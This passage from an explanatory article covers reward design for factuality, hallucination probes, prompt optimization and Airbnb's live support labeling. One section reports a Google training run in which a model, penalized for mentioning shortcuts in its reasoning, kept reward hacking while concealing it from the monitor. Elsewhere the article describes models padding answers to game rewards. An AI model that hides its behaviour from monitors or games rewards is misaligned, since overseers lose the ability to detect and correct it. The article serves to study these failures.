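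Removing a reward altogether had much larger effects. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factuality reward, the model gave short, direct answers and ignored the passages, and the share of sentences judged factual fell from 83% to 64%. Without the completeness reward, the model stayed concise and accurate but left out relevant information.

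The relevance model had trouble with background information. Wu and colleagues read 20 cases where it disagreed with the workers, and all 20 involved text that was related to the question but didn't directly answer it. The bicycle shop would have the same trouble with a sentence about how often the child rides, which may be useless to a mechanic or may explain why the brake wore out.

### Accurate answers to a different question

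In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the supporting passages came with the question. A general chatbot often has no such source, so a person or a program has to look up the facts. At Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) automated this step in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, using a tool called VeriScore. It uses a language model to split an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each claim, and uses a language model to decide whether the results support it. The original tool took about two minutes per answer. Running the steps in parallel cut this to under five seconds, fast enough to score answers during training.

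The obvious reward is factual precision, the share of claims that the search results support, but a model can raise its precision by saying less. If it assigns a 99% probability to its first claim and only 70% to its tenth, it can expect a higher score by stopping early. Adding a reward for the number of correct claims creates another problem, because the easiest correct claims may have little to do with the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

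Chen and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B,

where T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number supported. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the model as it was before this training, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

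They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with different weights and tested it on six sets of questions. The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
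| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the best precision had the worst win rate. Chen and colleagues found that the model had inflated both factuality scores with general statements that were true but irrelevant, so a team that looked only at those scores would have picked this version. Adding the relevance term recovered most of the lost win rate and lowered precision by a few points.

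Surprisingly, rewarding precision alone didn't make the answers less detailed. The "+ 1" in the formula may have helped. Its stated purpose is to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives an answer with one correct claim out of one a score of only 0.5, while 20 out of 20 scores 0.95. Answers did lose detail at an earlier stage of the project, when fine-tuning the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each question reduced supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer.

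The last row of the table shows how sensitive the balance is to λ. With λ at 0.1, going from 10 supported claims to 40 adds about 0.13 to the reward. Beating the original model's answer adds only 0.1, so the model can earn a higher reward by padding an answer even if the padding makes it worse. With λ at 0.01, the same 30 claims add 0.013. Chen and colleagues chose the version with no detail term as their main model.

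They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each pair matched a more precise answer with a less precise one of similar length. This gave nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. Matching the lengths kept the model from learning to raise precision by changing the length of its answers, but the pairs didn't reward staying on the subject.

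The final tests used the original VeriScore and a stronger judge than the one in training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the quirks of its graders. Still, both versions of VeriScore split answers into claims and check them against web searches, so they could make the same mistakes. No people checked the results. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that human checking costs $4 per answer.

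Other papers combine rewards differently. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a general preference score and a penalty for excessive length to its factuality reward. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) scores each sentence of a model's reasoning against evidence, as Wu and colleagues did with answers, but it averages the scores and adds the result to a reward for a correct final answer. Summing the scores encourages length because every acceptable sentence raises the reward. When they are averaged, an extra sentence raises the reward only if it scores above the average of the others, so there is a stronger incentive to drop a doubtful sentence and a weaker one to add a useful sentence.

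### Credit for "I don't know"

Chen and colleagues' precision term favors guessing, even when "I don't know" would be the best answer. An answer that says only "I don't know" contains no claims and scores 0. An answer with a single claim scores 0.5 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares most evaluations to a multiple-choice test on which a blank answer scores zero but a wild guess might be right. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday and guesses 10 September, it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses will get a higher accuracy score than one that admits it doesn't know. The post is mainly about the tests that developers use to compare models, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward.

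The talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a scoring rule to discourage guessing. A correct answer gets 1, "I don't know" gets 0, and a wrong answer gets a negative score that depends on how confident the model should be before it answers. If the penalty for a wrong answer is k and the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p). This is positive only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of 1, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, and a penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%.

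The same calculation reveals a weakness in Wu and colleagues' weights. A relevant sentence earns 0.3 for relevance, plus 0.5 if the factuality model accepts it or minus 0.5 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is

0.3 + 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.2,

where p is now the probability that the factuality model accepts the sentence. The summarizer gains from including any relevant sentence with more than a 20% chance of passing, even before the completeness reward gives it a further reason to include more. Giving factuality a larger weight helps only up to a point. As long as a false sentence loses exactly as much as a true one gains, the threshold can't rise above 50%.

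The bicycle shop might want the summarizer to mention a refund only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right. The penalty for a false sentence then has to be much larger than the reward for a true one. If the reward is 0.5 for truth and 0.3 for relevance, the penalty has to be 3.5, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.2 × 3.5. But with a penalty this large, if the factuality model is wrong about a fifth of the time, as Wu and colleagues' was, the summarizer may learn to leave out true sentences of the kinds that the factuality model tends to reject.

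### A reward from inside the model

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, explicitly rewarded a model for withdrawing doubtful claims (*Features as Rewards*, 2026). The reward comes from probes, which are small classifiers that take as input a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Earlier research had found that activations can carry information about whether a claim is true even when the model confidently states a false one.

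The researchers started with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and used web search to label them as supported or hallucinated. The researchers trained one probe to locate claims and a second to estimate the probability that a claim was hallucinated. On held-out data, the second probe had an ROC-AUC of 0.94.

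Training then worked as follows:

1. Gemma writes an answer, and the two probes flag the claims that are probably hallucinated.
2. In a separate context, Gemma looks at each flagged claim again. It can maintain the claim, retract it or correct it, and it writes the text to go with its choice.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. Both had learned to imitate Gemini's judgments of earlier attempts.
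4. The original Gemma also grades whether the text is readable and on topic. The reward is the product of these grades and the probe's score, so an unreadable correction earns almost nothing even if the probe likes it.

A retraction only has to identify the mistake and express doubt, while a correction also has to supply the right fact. The researchers expected retractions to be easier for the model to learn, so they steered training toward 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Without a constraint like this, a reward for admitting doubt could easily produce a model that retracts everything.

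The trained system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it wrote 32 versions of each retraction or correction and used the probes to choose the best. Only 10 percentage points of the reduction came from the trained model hallucinating less in the first place. Another 13 came from correcting or retracting false claims. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections and retractions while the model was still writing the answer, which reduced hallucinations in the rest of it.

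Much of this would have been possible without reinforcement learning. When the original Gemma received the same flags and could insert its own corrections, it achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained model reached without inserting corrections. The monitoring caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of the hallucinations that were caught, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

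The method's main advantage is its low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimated that having Gemini do the same grading with web search would have cost about $344,000. Asking Gemma to grade its own corrections from 1 to 10 would also be cheap, but it worked less well. When each method was used to choose among 256 versions, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

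The researchers looked for several signs of gaming:

| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids errors by claiming less | Claims per answer, without inserted notes | 63.4 after training, 63.6 before |
| Answers get worse in other ways | Gemini's blind choice between 1,000 pairs of answers | 50.9% for the trained model |
| The model loses other abilities | Ten standard benchmarks | Within about a point on nine, two points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge |
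| Training changes the activations that the reward probes read | The probes choose among corrections using the original or the trained model's activations | Almost the same success rates |

The first check tests for the shortcut that worried Chen and colleagues. With the notes inserted, the number of claims fell to 59.1, so a little of the reported reduction in hallucinations probably comes from making fewer claims. The second check would probably have caught a drift toward irrelevant facts. However, Gemini supplied the labels for the probes, measured the hallucinations and judged the blind comparison. If Gemini tends to mark a certain kind of false claim as correct, the probes may have learned to do the same, and the final evaluation wouldn't reveal the error. The researchers audited labels by hand, which reduces this risk.

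### Whether a trained-against detector can still monitor

A company with a good hallucination detector will want to use it both as a reward during training and as a monitor once the product is in use. But training can reduce the number of flags either because the model stops making the errors or because it makes them in a form the detector misses. Someone who sees only the flags can't tell which has happened.

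*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

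If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse. In a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the two runs may have differed in other ways.

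Google's model could avoid the penalty by leaving out the description of its shortcut while still taking it, because the penalty applied to the description. Prasad and colleagues' probes score the correction itself, which the model can't omit without losing the reward. During training, the probes also read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text. The model being trained can affect those activations only through the text it writes, so it can fool the probes only by finding wording that they misjudge. The grades for readability and relevance further restrict the wording it can use.

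Prasad and colleagues conclude that the model in their experiment learned the behavior more easily than it learned to evade the probes, but they accept that training for longer than their 360 steps might change this. The reward also never directly targeted the probes that flag hallucinations, because it depended on how the model handled a flag, not on whether it avoided one. At a fixed threshold, these probes had a precision of at least 85% on the trained model's answers. This is encouraging for a monitor kept out of the reward, but it's weak evidence about how well a monitor would work after months of use as a reward.

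Problems of this kind can also pass from one model to the next. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, discusses several incidents at Anthropic that resemble Google's ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning). Redwood argues that misleading reasoning could hide bad behavior or make deliberate misbehavior look accidental. If developers use such a model's reasoning to start training its successor, the successor could partly inherit the habit. Redwood adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on written reasoning to argue that its models are safe.

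The bicycle shop can check how well its detector still works by having people label fresh summaries before and after training. Suppose that before training, people find 50 hallucinations in 1,000 sentences and the detector catches 40 of them. After training, people find 30 and the detector catches 10. The detector's correct flags have fallen by 75%, but hallucinations have fallen by only 40%, and recall has dropped from 80% to 33%. Training has improved the summarizer, but the detector is now a poor monitor. The shop could keep the new summarizer and train a second detector on the 20 hallucinations that the first one missed, along with others like them. It would then have to keep the second detector out of the reward.

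## Using the labels to revise prompts and automated judges

Many teams use another company's language model and can't train its weights. They can still use labels to improve the prompts they send it. They group the labeled failures, change the instructions or add corrected examples, and test the new version on cases they held back.

### From failures to instructions

*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes this process at Nurture Boss, a company with an AI assistant for the apartment industry. The team read conversations and wrote a free-form note about anything that went wrong. An LLM sorted the notes into types of failure, and the team counted how often each type occurred. Three types accounted for over 60% of the problems: awkward conversation flow, failure to hand over to a person, and trouble with rescheduling.

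The assistant failed on 66% of requests involving dates, such as one for a tour "two weeks from now". The team wrote tests for these failures and eventually raised the success rate from 33% to 95%. The starting figure is rough because the team had annotated only dozens of conversations, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

Suppose the bicycle shop groups 60 faulty sentences and finds that 27 of them turn a customer's request into a promise by the shop. It could add an instruction to the summarizer's prompt: "Report a promise only if the letter says that the shop made one." The shop should then also test the new prompt on letters with real promises, because the summarizer may start leaving those promises out.

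### Retrieving corrected examples

Shreya Shankar, a researcher at UC Berkeley, published a flywheel design in July 2024 whose main parts leave the weights alone. *What I Read* (2024), a blog of reading notes, reproduces the caption of Shankar's diagram. It describes an "idealized" pipeline that validates inputs, retrieves examples for the prompt, evaluates outputs with both code and LLMs, and logs the results. Pan (2025), in *Data Flywheels for LLM Applications*, gives practical details for similar parts. At the bicycle shop, the pipeline could work like this:

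1. Code checks that the incoming letter is in a language the shop supports and isn't far too long.
2. The system converts the letter into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It uses this to find the three most similar letters in a database of past letters with corrected summaries, and adds all three pairs to the prompt.
3. The model writes the summary.
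4. Code checks that every date in the summary also appears in the letter. An LLM judge looks for promises that the letter doesn't support.
5. The system logs the letter, the prompt, the summary and the results of the checks. People label a sample of the logs, and their corrected summaries go into the database with a date.

If someone corrects the false refund on Monday, the correction can be in the prompt on Tuesday when another customer asks for a refund. A wrong correction would spread just as quickly, because the system would retrieve it for every similar letter. However, the shop can delete a bad example as soon as it finds one, and the dates help it find examples that predate a change in its refund policy. The database, like the training data, must exclude the test letters and any follow-up letters from the same customers.

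### Calibrating a judge

Each new prompt produces new summaries that the old labels don't apply to, so either people or an LLM judge must label them. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* (Yan, 2025) explains how to use human labels to check whether the judge is good enough.

The team first labels at least 200 outputs as pass or fail, including 50 to 100 fails. To get enough fails, Yan generates some of the outputs with smaller, weaker models, since their mistakes are more like those in real use than errors a strong model makes on request. For subjective questions, such as which of two summaries is more concise, Yan recommends choosing a winner or declaring a tie.

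The team then uses 75% of the labeled outputs to improve the judge's prompt and tests the judge on the other 25%. Each criterion gets its own judge, and a simple rule combines the verdicts. For example, a summary might pass only if every judge passes it. Yan has never seen a single judge work well on five to ten criteria at once. If a judge compares two outputs, the team should run it twice, once in each order, and count the result as a tie if its choice changes.

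Yan recommends measuring the judge's precision and recall on the fails, along with Cohen's kappa, which shows how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose the shop tests its judge on 100 sentences:

| | Person: fail | Person: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: fail | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| Judge: pass | 6 | 62 | 68 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The judge's precision is 24/32, or 75%, and its recall is 24/30, or 80%. It agrees with the person on 86 sentences. If the two had labeled at random, each with the same number of fails as before, they would both have said "fail" 0.30 × 0.32 = 9.6% of the time and both "pass" 0.70 × 0.68 = 47.6% of the time, for a total of 57.2%. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the most there could be:

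κ = (0.86 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.67.

Yan calls a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 substantial agreement and anything above 0.7 excellent. If 5% of sentences were faulty, a judge that passed every sentence would agree with people 95% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa also depends on how common faults are. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the shop's judge would have a kappa of only 0.35 if 5% of sentences were faulty. A test set with as many fails as Yan recommends therefore gives a judge a higher kappa than it would get on a typical day's output. The test set is also too small to measure recall precisely. If 80 of 200 labeled outputs are fails, the 25% held back for testing contains about 20 of them, and a measured recall of 80% could be off by about 18 percentage points.

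The human labels have errors too. Yan often sees a kappa as low as 0.2 to 0.3 between human annotators, and reports that tired annotators can miss half the defects. If a judge catches a defect that the annotator missed, the test counts it as a false alarm. A second person should therefore review the disagreements before the team changes the judge's prompt to match the labels.

Once the judge is good enough, the team can run it after every change. Yan gives the example of a product that must have a defect rate below 5%. If 3% of 200 outputs are defective, the true rate could be as high as 5.4%, so the team can't be confident it has met the requirement. With 400 outputs at the same defect rate, the upper limit drops to 4.7%.

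This calculation assumes the judge makes no mistakes. The shop's judge flagged 8 of 70 sound sentences, so it would report a defect rate of about 11% even for a perfect summarizer. The judge could still help compare two prompts, since false alarms would raise both rates by about the same amount. People have to label a sample themselves to find the actual rate. *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* also warns that automated judges can't make up for a team that has stopped reviewing outputs and customer feedback.

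### When the standard changes

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people partly work out what counts as a fail while they are labeling, whereas Yan's procedure assumes they know before they start. Their tool, EvalGen, uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria and write several possible checks for each, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. The user gives outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match these grades.

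Nine practitioners experienced in building LLM products tried EvalGen in sessions of 45 to 75 minutes. Their task was to check GPT-3.5's output on 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had to extract up to three well-known people or other entities and describe each in a sentence. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers analyzed the transcripts.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by failing any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this change of standards criteria drift.

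Participants also disagreed about what a criterion meant. All of them wanted to rule out hashtags, and EvalGen gave two of them the same check, which looked for the "#" character. The check matched the grades of one, who would accept "Nike" without the "#", but not those of the other, who didn't want "Nike" extracted from a hashtag at all. The nine participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7 when asked whether the checks matched their grades.

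The study was small and each person took part only once, so it can't show how standards change over months. Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's standards would settle with more time, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw. The researchers suggest that people may need to grade again whenever the outputs change. Husain reports a similar case at the software company Honeycomb, where a colleague reviewing an assistant's database queries realized that he had judged edge cases inconsistently.

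If standards can change within an hour, labels from January and June may not mean the same thing. Suppose the bicycle shop's annotators fail 8% of sentences in both months. The summarizer may be no better, or it may have improved while the annotators became stricter. To find out, the shop can mix 300 of January's sentences into June's batch without marking which are old. If the annotators now fail 12% of the old sentences, the summarizer's failure rate by June's standard has fallen from about 12% to 8%. A sample of 300 leaves the 12% uncertain by almost four points, so the shop would need a larger one to be sure.

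Drift toward leniency is more worrying for a flywheel. The participants who relaxed their rule on proper nouns did so after seeing what the model produced. Annotators who get used to a model's faults will record an improvement even if the outputs stay the same. Adding their labels to the judge's prompt would make the judge more lenient too. The January sentences would reveal the change, because annotators would now pass some they had failed before. The shop could then decide which standard it wants and relabel the older examples for that criterion.

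### Letting a program rewrite the prompt

A prompt optimizer automates the cycle of reading failures and changing instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe one that works as follows:

1. It runs the current prompt on three training examples and collects the outputs, their scores and any written feedback, such as a list of the documents that a search missed.
2. A language model reads all of this and proposes a new prompt.
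3. If the new prompt scores higher on the same three examples, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates.
4. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool and repeats the process until it has used up its budget.

GEPA keeps each prompt that gets the best score on at least one validation example, unless another candidate makes it redundant. When choosing which prompt to revise, it favors those that lead on more examples. At the bicycle shop, it could keep a prompt that is best for refund requests even if another is better overall, and later improve on either. On four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the optimizer always started from the prompt with the best average so far.

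People can also write the feedback. An annotator's note that "the customer asked for a refund but nobody promised one" gives the optimizer much more information than a fail label alone.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. The six tasks included answering questions from several documents, following precise instructions, protecting private data and solving math problems. The experiments used two small models from 2025, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini.

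| Model | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Original prompts | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | GRPO (changes weights) | 48.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | GEPA (changes prompts) | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Original prompts | 53.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | GEPA prompts written for Qwen3 8B | 62.0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | GEPA | 65.2 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, a set of competition math problems, GRPO scored 38 and GEPA 32. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, compared with an average of about 3,900 for GEPA. Optimizing the prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini on all six tasks cost $86.

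For most of the comparison, GRPO trained only a small set of added weights. On one task, the researchers trained all the weights and found a similar gap. But they didn't compare GEPA with fine-tuning on human corrections, which a team with many corrected summaries would probably try first.

These tasks also come with automatic scoring, while the bicycle shop would have to score each new summary with its LLM judge. An optimizer that tries many prompts could find one that exploits the judge's mistakes, much as a model trained with reinforcement learning can exploit its reward model. People should therefore label fresh outputs from the winning prompt before the shop adopts it.

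Small changes to a prompt can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. When Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for harmful prompts, it found one that cut GPT-5 Mini's score on competition math from 76% to 10%. The prompt only added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the instructions. Most responses ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of an actual answer.

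### Replit's loop from production failures to fixes

Replit, whose coding agent builds complete applications from plain-English requests, has automated much more of the process. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a system called Telescope that reconstructs users' sessions from logs, summarizes what went wrong in each and groups similar summaries. An agent reads these groups, proposes a fix and drafts the code change. It then tests the change on ViBench, a benchmark based on anonymized requests from Replit's users. For each request, the coding agent builds an application, and a second agent uses it in a browser to check whether it works.

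Engineers decide which problems are worth pursuing and whether to release a fix. Replit also runs A/B tests on most changes that affect the agent, including prompt and tool changes, because some changes that did well on benchmarks made the product worse for users.

In one case, Telescope found a small but growing group of sessions in which programming environment setup was failing. The overall statistics hadn't revealed the problem. The agent wrote a patch and a test for it, ViBench showed no harm to ordinary cases, and engineers released the fix the same day. User sentiment then recovered.

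Anthropic's *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026), which announces a talk by Replit's president, promises "compounding overnight gains". One successful fix doesn't show that gains compound, and ZenML gives no figures for the overall improvement. Replit did find that errors compound within a project, as most models did worse when extending their own code.

Replit also found that a fixed prompt didn't keep its agent reliable in long sessions. According to ZenML's *Decision-Time Guidance for Long-Trajectory Agentic Coding Systems* (2026), Replit now adds short, temporary reminders when the agent needs them, so each request contains only the guidance relevant to it, as with retrieved examples.

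### Prompt changes compared with fine-tuning

| | Changing the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to edit, then a round of tests | A training dataset and a training run, then the same tests |
| Undoing a change | Restore the old text or delete one instruction | Restore the old weights; removing one lesson usually means training again |
| Cost | No training, but longer prompts make every request more expensive | Training costs more at the start, but a smaller model may then be good enough |
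| New base model | The text carries over but needs testing | The dataset carries over, but training has to start again |

Prompts are the natural place to start because a team can try a new prompt and drop it the same day. *What We've Learned From A Year of Building with LLMs* recommends starting with them, and *AI Product Engineering Notes* puts further training last, after improvements to retrieval, context and the surrounding software.

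Fine-tuning makes more sense when a product handles many similar requests. Pan cites an Nvidia demonstration in which a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters was about 98% as accurate as a 70-billion-parameter model at choosing and using tools for a human-resources chatbot. The smaller model cost 98.6% less to run, a saving that could soon pay for the training.

When a better base model comes out, a prompt stays more useful than fine-tuned weights do. The prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the 12.2 points gained by optimizing for GPT-4.1 Mini directly. Weights fine-tuned for Qwen3 8B couldn't be moved to GPT-4.1 Mini. The GEPA result covers only one pair of models, though, and instructions that work around an old model's weaknesses could make a new one perform worse.

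The team can also reuse the labeled test inputs and the judge when it changes models. Yan describes switching from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 by changing one line of configuration, starting the tests and checking the results after lunch. But a judge can go out of date, just as a trained detector does, so people still need to label some of the new model's outputs before the team relies on the judge's results.

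## Airbnb customer support: labels collected during the work

Support workers at Airbnb labeled a model's suggestions while they were answering customers, whereas most of the labeling described so far happens later, when someone reviews the outputs. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used these labels to retrain its own models. The "agents" in the title are the human support workers.

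Airbnb's system is a form of RAG with three models. A retriever searches about ten thousand documents for the 75 that best fit the customer's message. A ranker cuts these down to eight, and a generator writes a reply based on them. The support worker sees two suggested replies in random order and gives four labels.

| Label | What the worker records | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | Which reply is better, and whether it is slightly better, better or significantly better | Generator |
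| Adoption | Whether the worker will use the reply, with reasons in free text | Generator |
| Relevance | Whether each document behind the reply was useful | Retriever and ranker |
| Missing knowledge | Anything the worker relied on that the system didn't supply | Mainly the retriever, also the ranker |

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a guest complains about being charged for a reservation that the host hasn't accepted yet. The worker can choose from a help article, an internal policy, a similar past case and the reservation's status, which is "pending". The past case also concerns a reservation that wasn't accepted, but the cause there was a failed payment. A reply based on it would sound plausible but be wrong, and a relevance label can record that the past case doesn't apply.

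Relevance labels cover only the documents the system retrieved. If the bicycle shop's system never retrieves the policy on repeat repairs, labeling the documents it does retrieve won't show that the policy is missing. The person writing the reply is in a good position to notice.

### Relevance labels for retrieval

Earlier, relevance labels served as a reward for the model that writes. At Airbnb they train the models that choose what the writer reads.

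Like the bicycle shop's search for similar letters, the retriever works by comparing embeddings. Airbnb trained it with a ranking loss that compares a relevant passage with irrelevant ones. In its usual form, this loss is

loss = −log [ e^s(q, d⁺) / (e^s(q, d⁺) + Σ e^s(q, d⁻)) ],

where s is a scaled similarity score, q is the message, d⁺ is a relevant passage and the sum runs over the irrelevant passages d⁻. With only one irrelevant passage, this becomes −log σ(s(q, d⁺) − s(q, d⁻)), which is the reward model's loss with similarities in place of scores.

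Some of the irrelevant passages were ones that workers had rejected, and the rest were random passages from the same training batch. The retriever usually learns more from the rejected ones, because it had wrongly selected them as relevant. For a letter about a squealing brake, the shop's retriever would learn little from a random passage about opening hours, but more from a price list for new brakes.

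The ranker reads the message and one passage together and predicts "relevant" or "not relevant". The probability it gives to "relevant" is the passage's score. Airbnb retrieved only 75 passages because retrieving more improved recall little, and it passed only eight to the generator because passing more made replies less helpful.

The retriever performed best when its training data included labels that a reviewer had disputed, while the ranker performed best when trained on labels that the reviewer had accepted. This is probably because a few bad passages among the retriever's 75 do little harm, whereas a bad passage among the ranker's eight leaves less room for passages the generator needs.

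### ORPO: fine-tuning with a penalty

Airbnb trained the generator, an open model called Mixtral 8x7B, with odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), a method from Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*. Like DPO, it learns directly from preference pairs. Hong and colleagues had noticed that when they fine-tuned a small model on preferred answers alone, the rejected answers became more probable too. ORPO therefore adds a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

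loss = −log P(chosen) + λ · [−log σ(log(odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)))],

where odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y)), P(y) is the model's average probability per token (a geometric mean) and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If P is 0.6 for both answers, the odds are equal and the term in square brackets is 0.69. If P for the rejected answer falls to 0.4, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, and the term falls to 0.37. Unlike RLHF with a KL penalty, ORPO doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model for comparison.

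The choice of preference method probably mattered less than the data. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) compares ten such methods on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, fine-tuning without preferences averaged 8.13, ORPO averaged 8.93, and the best method averaged 9.18.

### The pilot

Forty workers labeled more than 5,000 cases while serving US-based customers through a messaging channel. Replies were due within hours, which left time for labeling. Each worker labeled about 11 cases per day, a rate at which 40 people would take two to three working weeks to label 5,000 cases. Model updates took weeks with these live labels, compared with three months under the old process, in which annotators labeled logged and simulated conversations offline, in spreadsheets and a labeling tool.

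The table compares the existing system with two retrained versions, one using offline labels and one using live labels. Recall@75 is the share of relevant documents that appear among the 75 retrieved, and precision@8 is the share of the top eight that are relevant. Citation overlap is the number of documents that both the model and the worker cited, divided by the number that at least one of them cited. If the model cites a and b while the worker cites a, c and d, the overlap is 1/4.

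| Measure | Existing system | Offline labels | Live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision@8 | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Citation overlap | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Live labels gave the best result on every measure, but retraining on offline labels had already achieved between 41% and 70% of each gain. Collecting labels during the work therefore accounts for only about half of the difference between the first and last columns. The generator now received about 3.3 relevant passages out of eight, up from 2.9.

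Citation overlap rose by 38% after retraining, but only to 0.134, which is still very low. If the model and the worker each cited four documents and had just one in common, the overlap would be slightly higher, at 1/7, or 0.143. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, since two documents can state the same policy, but many replies could still rest on the wrong document.

The test also favored the model trained on live labels. Zhao and colleagues trained it on the earliest 90% of the live-labeled cases and tested on the latest 10%, so its training and test labels came from the same process. The model trained on offline labels had to match the judgments of people who used a different tool, on different cases, from those behind its training labels. A fairer test would have had a third group label the test cases.

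The helpfulness score has a similar weakness because it comes from two automated graders, a reward model and GPT-4 with seven yes-or-no prompts. Each agreed with expert labels about 80% of the time. The direct human comparison is better evidence. People preferred the retrained system's reply 60% of the time and the existing system's 33% of the time, with no preference in the rest. The adoption rate also rose by 4.5%, though Zhao and colleagues don't give the rate itself.

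They also don't report a second round of retraining. The pilot shows that one turn of the flywheel improved the system and that turns can be much faster, but it can't show whether the gains compound.

The median time for each of the four labels was between one and two minutes, but the averages ran from 3.4 to 4.6 minutes because some labels took far longer. At 11 cases a day, the averages add up to nearly three hours of labeling per worker. The longest times may include periods when a worker left the form open and did something else. Zhao and colleagues say that participants stayed about as productive as workers who weren't labeling, but they give no figures. A company that wanted to copy the design should still measure how much working time the labels take before assuming that it is negligible.

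### Preferred replies and the right sources

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues varied the preference pairs used to train the generator. They first used all pairs in which the worker rated one reply "better" or "significantly better". They then kept only the pairs with an adopted reply.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.694 | 0.123 |
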